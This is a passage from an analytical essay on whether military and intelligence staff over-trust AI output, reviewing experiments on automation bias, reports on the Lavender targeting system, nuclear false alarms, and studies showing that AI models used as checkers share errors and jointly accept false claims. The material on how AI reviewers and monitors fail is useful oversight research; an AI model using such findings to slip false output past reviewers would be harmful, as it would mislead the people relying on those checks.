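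Time pressure did affect how far pathologists moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's estimate, the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. Hurried pathologists gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight, but not enough to cross the threshold more often.

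Rosbach and colleagues also report that errors in the cases of automation bias were larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points versus 19.4). Each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all images, the AI improved pathologists' estimates, and with its help they lost little accuracy when they hurried.

### Why the experiments disagree

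Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's participants were under much stronger pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. The number of seconds alone doesn't explain the pattern. A lenient 60-second timer increased reliance in the alien puzzles, while a strict five-second limit did not increase it in luggage screening. Military experiments also use limits of a few seconds, such as the seven or ten seconds allowed in an aircraft-identification task, but a limit that is ample for one task may be far too short for another.

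The size of the time cut relative to the work is a more promising explanation. Participants who got the AI's recommendation immediately cut their time on the alien puzzles by almost half. In luggage screening, average response time fell by about a third, from 4.8 to 3.2 seconds, and people could still do most of the search.

Rieger and colleagues also point out that their aid gave people little reason to rely on it, since hurried participants were right 83.7% of the time and the aid 85%. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, unaided participants scored 0.66 without a timer and 0.51 with one, while the AI scored 0.70, so its lead grew from 0.04 to 0.19. On this account, people rely more on a machine when hurry harms their own performance more than the machine's. The pathologists' results fit too, since hurry reduced their unaided accuracy only a little and their reliance rose only a little.

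This seems the best explanation, but it can't be complete, because people don't know precisely how good they or the machine are. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary of the results, people given 12 seconds noticed fewer of the system's mistakes than people given 25. Participants needed to take the most care when the advice was wrong, but time pressure made them less able to tell when that was.

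When advice arrives could also matter. On the alien puzzles, time pressure raised over-reliance less, from 36% to 44%, when people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. But Rieger and Manzey found that it was late advice that made up for time pressure. Work by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, may reconcile these results. Shortening the time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, while shortening the time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. A person who has already answered and has only seconds left may keep that answer.

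An analyst can be in either position. One who has followed a brigade for months already has a view, and may stick to it when a contradictory machine summary arrives just before a briefing. Another who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ship has no prior view and can do very little alone in two minutes, so the comparison with the alien puzzles suggests that time pressure would increase reliance on the chatbot. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used fabricated intelligence.

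Time pressure may also make people feel less responsible for their decisions. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with four or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with four. AI advice lowered it from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI, but the only effect they report on how often participants attacked came from the type of scenario. The 2.5-point drop under time pressure is small, but its direction is worrying because students in Skitka's flight simulation who felt less responsible followed more wrong instructions.

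### When AI gives time back

AI can also relieve time pressure by shortening the work that leaves no time for checking. Nitzl and colleagues tested this, using the seven unhurried German analysts as the standard. They gave 29 soldiers, most of them students of intelligence, 30 minutes to do the same task. Fourteen had an AI tool that could answer questions from the articles with references, summarise each article, and mark names, places and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

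The articles concerned the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, about which governments gave conflicting accounts. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were included as distractions. Participants spent 25 minutes answering questions and citing a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge how likely various statements were.

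The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experienced analysts', by about a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. They did not feel more confident in their judgements. This is reassuring, because people who had a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did feel more confident.

The advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the attack had injured. On questions that required weighing arguments or contradictory accounts, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The tool seems to have helped soldiers find relevant passages more than it helped them judge what to believe.

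This is still good evidence that AI isn't simply one more danger for people in a hurry. The group without AI ran short of time and got through fewer articles, and an operator who never reaches the relevant report can't notice that it contradicts a false one. The experiment has limits. Every participant had the same 30 minutes, so it shows that AI helped under a time limit, but not whether the limit made AI more helpful. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The researchers planted no false answers in the tool, so the scores don't show whether its users would have caught one.

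The tool's developers encountered that risk. The version that soldiers used shortened articles mainly by cutting parts of sentences. When the developers tried other settings, the summaries included too much information from the model's training data that was not in the articles. A soldier with 25 minutes for 50 articles would notice such an addition only by opening the original, which the summaries are meant to make unnecessary.

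## Whether military personnel trust AI too much or too little

Unlike the German soldiers who searched news articles with an AI tool, most participants in experiments on over-trust have been students, doctors or members of the public. Military staff might do worse than these groups because they work fast and learn to follow procedure, or better because they train for decisions that can kill people. Legal scholars and ethicists often assume they will do worse. Experiments with cadets and serving personnel have mostly found the opposite, but reports from the war in Gaza describe officers approving a machine's targets in seconds.

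### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the public on a job that junior military staff might do. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. About half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were right.

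Horowitz and Kahn expected something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The results fitted this pattern. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

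In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. For the main comparison, they used only the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

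These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public), and the AI was right in about half of those. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, which predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

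Even these rates include trials in which a participant had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no correct answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is little better than chance. If both groups were about as accurate on the test aircraft, which were easier, cadets gave up roughly one in nine of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the public about one in three.

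| How often participants switched to a wrong AI answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Of those with wrong advice (model prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Of those where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of all trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But many of these "rejections" were probably cases of agreement. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those (89%) as rejections. If the cadets were as accurate as in the practice round, they had already given the right answer in about 200 of the 229 and had no reason to switch.

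That would leave about 30 real rejections in some 60 disagreements. Cadets may still have rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, but the 44.4% figure does not measure how often they did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

### Why the cadets did better

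Defense One (2026) said that West Point cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody trained one group of cadets and compared it with an untrained group. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

The two groups differed in many other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used a chatbot. The cadets were all at one American academy, more of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They were also much better at the task. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with their own answer, so following the AI may have been sensible for many members of the public.

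The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's after the statistical model adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, beliefs about AI and background in it. None of these other measures predicted who followed wrong advice. If education about AI had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have made fewer such errors, and they did not. The model tests only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. The cadets may also have taken a military task more seriously.

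Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. The matched public sample hardly responded to either description.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in service it might be, since a tested system usually deserves more reliance than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. The cadets relied on a claim they could not check, a habit that an adversary or an over-optimistic supplier could exploit.

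### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with a much larger military group, 2,015 Israeli personnel. They built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use to select targets. Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes based on information from either the replica or human intelligence officers.

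Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from humans than when it came from AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information closed the gap between the two sources. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

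This is the best evidence that serving personnel do not automatically defer to a machine. It is less clear whether their caution was algorithm aversion, since someone who believes that AI makes more targeting mistakes than intelligence officers do has good reason to hold it to a higher standard. With more than 2,000 participants, even a small difference between the sources could also be statistically significant, so strong evidence of aversion does not show that the aversion was large.

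Officers can approve fewer strikes without getting better at spotting false targets. An officer who rejects a tenth of an AI's targets at random looks cautious but still approves about nine-tenths of its errors. In signal detection terms, the Israeli result concerns participants' criterion (how readily they approved strikes), not their sensitivity (how well they told false targets from real ones).

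Added detail could help or harm. Real detail gives an officer something to check, but a language model that invents a target can also invent an intercept and a phone record to support it. An officer who cannot check them will see what looks like a well-documented case. If detail makes people more willing to act on an AI's information, invented detail may have the same effect.

Greater trust in human sources may also have made the false report about the Chinese ship more convincing. The report's standard format hid the chatbot's part in it, so if American officials share the Israeli preference for human intelligence, they would have trusted the finding more than if they had known about the chatbot.

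### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

The Australian Army funded experiments in which AI seemed to have hardly any influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a camera. Participants were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

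Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions, even in lower-resolution footage. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also note that they had warned participants the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The trainees could not always judge the clips correctly by eye. In one of the two sets, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. By these estimates, they wrongly shot the stranger in most of the camera clips. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce this mistake. Dobos and colleagues describe the right choices as fairly obvious, which is hard to reconcile with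 these numbers.

The labels may have had some effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that 54 people took part in one round and 27 in another, with changes to the clips in between. Only four of the 81 had combat experience, and ten had operated a remote weapon. Still, of the military experiments, this one gives the clearest sign that ignoring a machine can have bad consequences.

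### When there is nothing left to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants saw eight aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

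In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. In the university experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Judging by the university figures, people gave up about half of the right answers that the robot contradicted.

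The robot's appearance mattered little. A version that displayed its verdict in a text box still persuaded people to change their minds 65.1% of the time. Doubt about their own memory seems to have mattered more. University participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence at an average of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Online participants also rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves. In fact, its advice was random, but participants could not have worked this out because the researchers never told them which answers were correct.

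These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. The contrast with West Point is still large. When their right answers were contradicted, cadets gave up roughly 11% of them, the matched public about 35%, and Holbrook's university participants about half. Military training might explain some of the difference between cadets and civilians, but it can't explain the difference between the two civilian groups.

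A likelier reason is that people could check the aircraft against a guide, whereas Holbrook's symbols had vanished before the robot spoke. This fits Lyell and Coiera's argument about the effort of checking. The Australian trainees could see the stranger on the screen and paid the labels little attention. A direct test would give cadets a task like Holbrook's that makes them rely on memory.

Another experiment suggests that cadets can trust AI too much when they have no fact to check. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises for three months. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

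After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway. The dilemma was also moral and had no correct answer, so changing sides was not necessarily an error. But the cadets gave the robot's advice about as much weight as a person's, unlike the Israeli personnel, who preferred human intelligence.

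An operator reading a fabricated intercept is often closer to Holbrook's participants than to the West Point cadets, because no real communication exists to check it against. The West Point test also included harder aircraft, some with one of the three identifying features completely hidden, but Kahn and colleagues left these out of their main comparison because participants could not verify the advice. Those trials would have been closer to the problem of fabricated intelligence.

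### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The most serious evidence of over-trust comes from a real war. According to a report in the NZ Herald, the Israeli system Lavender gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, writes that Lavender looks for patterns such as frequent changes of phone number or contact with numbers linked to those groups. Another system, Where's Daddy, alerts officers when a target returns home. GRIP also notes that little is known about the data or how the systems process it.

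In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

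One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. In 20 seconds, an officer can confirm a name and a voice but can't seriously examine why the software linked someone to a militant group.

In a footnote to their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. On this account, the problem was the level of error that policy allowed, not operators trusting the machine too much.

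Other reports support parts of both versions. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British Army officer said that Israeli target officers were apparently content with an 80% probability. If the scores were accurate, one in five people who scored exactly 80% would not be militants. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports the Israeli military's statement that it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. According to media accounts, the analyst merely confirms the target. That disagreement is about Habsora, also called the Gospel, which reportedly focuses on buildings, so it cannot settle what happened with Lavender.

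Both explanations can be true. If commanders accept a score as sufficient, officers have little reason to investigate further, and quick approval becomes normal. Approving names unchecked counts as automation bias whether the habit comes from the officer or from an order, but the remedy differs. Teaching officers to doubt the scores would achieve little if their orders told them to accept anything above 80%.

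RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that staff should corroborate a system's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or a human source, unless the identification is nearly certain. This check is independent only if the system did not already use the second source to calculate its score. Lavender reportedly uses phone data, so checking its output against the same phone records would add little.

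Lavender's errors would mostly come from misreading real data, not from fabricated intelligence. But the reports suggest that staff may do little checking when a system produces names faster than they can investigate them.

### Why the experiments and the war might differ

A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching, and they may have. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which described the project in advance, called it an "experimental survey". People filling in a survey know that someone will read their answers, and they don't have a commander waiting for more targets.

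The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. West Point cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the test, however well they did, and their mistakes harmed no one. Real danger might make them more careful. Israeli personnel were most wary of the AI when more civilians were at risk, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. But danger can also make waiting risky, as it did for the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado. The experiments therefore don't show whether higher stakes would produce more trust or less.

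Repetition probably matters more. Each cadet judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with an adviser that was wrong about half the time, whereas an officer may use a system for months and find it right nearly every time. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts that people check a system less as it builds up a good record, so the West Point test may underestimate automation bias in routine use. Tossell's cadets worked with their adviser for three months, but the test at the end concerned moral choices, not factual errors.

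Cadets are also imperfect substitutes for officers. They are young, used to computers and still being assessed, and they haven't spent years depending on a particular system. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants and mid-career officers. The Israeli experiment is stronger on this point because its participants were military personnel, although approving simulated strikes may not be part of their normal work.

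None of these experiments properly tested omission errors. At West Point, some trials included no advice, but participants could not revise their answers on those trials, so the researchers could not measure whether anyone had missed something because the AI gave no advice. In targeting, even an operator who distrusts every AI recommendation might make an omission error, such as failing to notice that a naval building has become a school because no warning appears beside its name.

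The biggest gap in these studies, for the question of fabricated intelligence, is that none supported a wrong answer with fake evidence, such as a fake photograph or an invented intercept. The West Point adviser misidentified what was in a real picture, the Australian labels misdescribed real video, and Holbrook's robot gave an opinion with no evidence. Cadets who trust their own eyes over a label are well protected when the label is wrong, but the same confidence could be a weakness when the picture itself is fake.

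### What each side can fairly conclude

Researchers who think the fear of automation bias is exaggerated have good grounds to reject the idea that soldiers inevitably approve whatever a machine recommends. Israeli personnel were more cautious about AI than about human intelligence, and most cadets kept their correct answers when they could see the evidence. The Australian result gives armed forces reason to worry also about staff who ignore useful warnings. But none of these studies showed participants fabricated intelligence, so researchers cannot conclude that military staff would catch it.

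Those who fear over-trust can point out that even the cadets gave up perhaps one right answer in nine when the AI contradicted them, although checking was easy. Holbrook's experiments give reason to expect more errors when checking is impossible, but nobody has shown how many more errors soldiers would make. The Lavender reports, if accurate, suggest that an armed force can organise its work so that hardly anyone checks. They don't establish that the officers were unusually trusting, because an officer who distrusted every score could still have approved the names under orders.

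If an AI system contradicted 20 of an operator's correct judgements in a week, the operator would abandon about two of them at the rough rate for West Point cadets, or about ten at the rate for Holbrook's university participants. Which estimate is better depends on which experiment is closer to the operator's job.

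## Whether a human reviewer can be relied on to stop a false report

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces make similar promises about lesser decisions, usually by saying that a person will review the machine's output before anyone acts on it. This review is a reliable safeguard only if the reviewer can reach evidence that the machine did not shape, has time to use it, is inclined to doubt the machine, and has the authority to halt the action. If each of these four conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66).

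Human review has an impressive record in nuclear early warning, where crews use satellites and radars to watch for missile launches.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure.

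Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, released as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they rightly began the alert procedures. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that it did not match the warning. The satellites that detect rocket exhaust and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines, although the display had more than 200 on their way. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard.

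On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that operated early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

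### Evidence the machine did not shape

The American officers had excellent independent evidence, but Petrov had less than the usual story suggests. His crew could look at an image from the satellite's sensors that did not confirm a launch, but the image came from the same satellites as the alarm. Petrov also said, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that radar operators had told him they saw no missiles. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* identifies these as ground-based radars, which detect missiles only once they rise above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that Russian satellites would detect a launch from the American missile fields tens of minutes before such radars could. So in the first minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

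Petrov therefore relied mostly on background knowledge. His briefings had said that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before.

This reasoning would have failed in 1979, because the test software simulated a mass attack, which is what American officers expected a real one to look like. Fabricated intelligence is usually more like that simulation than like the five missiles reported to Petrov, since language models tend to produce plausible statements and forgers try to.

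The American officers' method is also hard to apply to most intelligence reports. They could conclude that an alarm was false when the sensors showed nothing, because a real attack would almost certainly have shown up. If an officer gives an alarm a 50% chance of being real, and the satellites would detect a real mass attack 99 times in 100, then detecting nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If an analyst gives a report about a ship's cargo the same 50% chance, but a second source would confirm a true report only one time in ten, then hearing nothing from that source lowers the chance only to 47%.

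Even good sensors can rule out only some kinds of attack. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues conclude that Russia's satellites could rule out an attack from the American missile fields, but not one by Tridents in the Atlantic. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators.

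The best reason to think this premise still holds is that a modern operator can often consult more sensors than anyone could in 1979. But the operator also has to know which sensors' data the software has already used or interpreted. Otherwise, an officer who compares three summaries from one model may believe that three sources agree. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the programme behind Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. It could do so through ordinary intelligence systems, even if governments keep it out of nuclear command.

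### Time to use it

The 1979 check was fast because the satellites and radars were already running, the data already reached several headquarters, and staff had a procedure for comparing it. Such preparation is the strongest defence of the time premise, since it can reduce a check to seconds.

There was still little time to catch the error. The National Security Archive quotes the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, which describe a night call telling Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he planned to call Carter, his assistant, William Odom, called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980, when a faulty computer produced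 further false alarms.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI would give human reviewers more time by recognising launches sooner. Even a very accurate system could make a rare mistake, and that mistake could start a nuclear war, so staff would have to verify each warning. If the system saved two minutes and verification took three, decision-makers would have a minute less than before. The paper contains no measurements, and staff might be able to verify a warning while leaders were still joining a call.

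They also distinguish two causes of time shortage. A missile's flight takes less than 30 minutes, and no commander can change that. The reported pace of targeting in Gaza came from commanders who wanted more targets. Most intelligence reports don't concern missiles in flight, so a headquarters could often allow more time for review.

### A disposition to doubt

Soviet officers were surprisingly willing to question their machines. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically ordered about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and all the others recognised the order as a mistake. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and believed that a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm. The response to the earlier false order suggests that he may have underestimated career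 soldiers.

But these officers doubted their equipment partly because it often failed. Operators of a more reliable system see fewer errors and tend to check less, so this argument for relying on human review weakens as AI improves.

Incentives can also discourage reviewers from doubting a system. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides a system will take the blame personally, while one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the AI. They also cite an anonymous Israeli source, who told *+972* that targeting staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Petrov was reprimanded a few days after his correct decision, though for mistakes in the logbook.

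Operators can also doubt a machine too much. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), by a researcher who also worked on the West Point experiment, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer handles it better and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The Navy can be confident of this because it sees the result of every launch within seconds. Intelligence staff often never learn whether a report was true, so they have much less basis for deciding when to trust a machine.

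### The authority to halt the action

Petrov is sometimes credited with saving the world, and the BBC's account supports this by describing retaliation as Soviet protocol. Podvig, however, considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm appears to have gone automatically up the entire chain of command, so Petrov could have added his opinion but not stopped it. The headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have had a chance to recognise the mistake.

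Even if they had all believed the alarm, the next step open to the leadership was a "preliminary command", which allowed launch orders to pass through the communications system. The leadership would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

The case for human authority is strongest when nothing irreversible can happen unless several people agree to it. This safeguard depends little on any one reviewer, since a hesitant or slow reviewer does no harm. If an action instead goes ahead unless somebody objects, a reviewer has to intervene in time and be confident enough to interrupt other people's work.

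In his 1979 memo, Brown told Carter that the episode gave "considerable reassurance" about human control. The public record partly supports him. At least nine false alarms in the Soviet Union, Russia and the United States between 1978 and 1995 are known in some detail, and none led to a launch. But nine successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the people and procedures involved missed 28% of false alarms, they would still stop nine in a row about one time in 20. Including the many more minor alarms would strengthen the record, but few of them tested the whole system.

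The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that conditions were also fairly favourable. If one of the American alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis, officials might have launched bombers or done worse. Confidence in reviewers may also make prevention seem less urgent. NORAD had wanted a separate computer for testing before November 1979, but did not get the money. The Pentagon included one among its corrective measures only after the alarms of June 1980.

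### Adding more reviewers

Adding reviewers does little to stop false reports if they all read the same report with no new evidence, because they will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of false reports. If their mistakes were independent, only 6.4% would get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but the figure stays near 40% if they mostly miss the same ones.

Some false reports contain nothing for a reader to notice, so adding reviewers does not help catch them. Suppose 35% of false reports have no visible flaw, and each reviewer independently misses about 8% of the others. One reviewer then misses about 40% of all false reports, and three together still miss about 35%. If one of the three can check a separate source that exposes 60% of the reports with no visible flaw, the share missed falls to about 14%, a much larger gain than the two extra reviewers provided.

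The senior officers who approved the West Midlands Police report apparently added no new evidence. Later readers may also check a report less carefully because they assume earlier readers have already checked it.

Adding independent reviewers also blocks more true reports. If each of three reviewers can veto a report, and each wrongly stops 10% of true ones, together they stop about 27%. A headquarters that loses a quarter of its true reports will probably press its reviewers to approve more.

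Adding people can increase the danger when any of them can act alone. At the Soviet command centres' error rate of one in 30, the chance that at least one of 30 independent centres would obey a false order is about 64%. A second person makes a mistake less likely only if both must agree before anything happens.

### A second AI as the checker

Using another AI model as the reviewer would be quick and cheap, but two models can share mistakes just as two people can. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

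p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, 3.7% do.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on sets of fixed claims. In their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. When the researchers instead tried to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, this figure fell to 9.1% because the verdicts were more accurate, not because the errors were less alike.

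Choosing models from different families, which usually means different developers, helped little. With one method of reading internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

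Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both must be wrong about one of those claims. Checking for such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot detect errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

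The overlap in errors can be greatest where a model is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI systems' grades for material such as essays and chatbot replies with human grades. One system, Jev, gives only probabilities, while the others were language models that can reason before answering. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. However, grading is partly a matter of taste, so some of these "errors" may reflect a shared convention about marking.

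Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. With errors this correlated, even 1,000 judges would provide less information than 2.6 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, estimates that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge.

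None of these experiments used intelligence reports, and in most of them models judged the same material without further evidence. A second model is more useful when it can consult the original documents. If a summary of ten intercepts mentions an eleventh, a checker that has the ten originals can search them all in seconds and find that the eleventh is missing. A checker that sees only the summary can only judge whether the eleventh sounds plausible. Neither check would catch a forgery among the originals.

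### The triage trap

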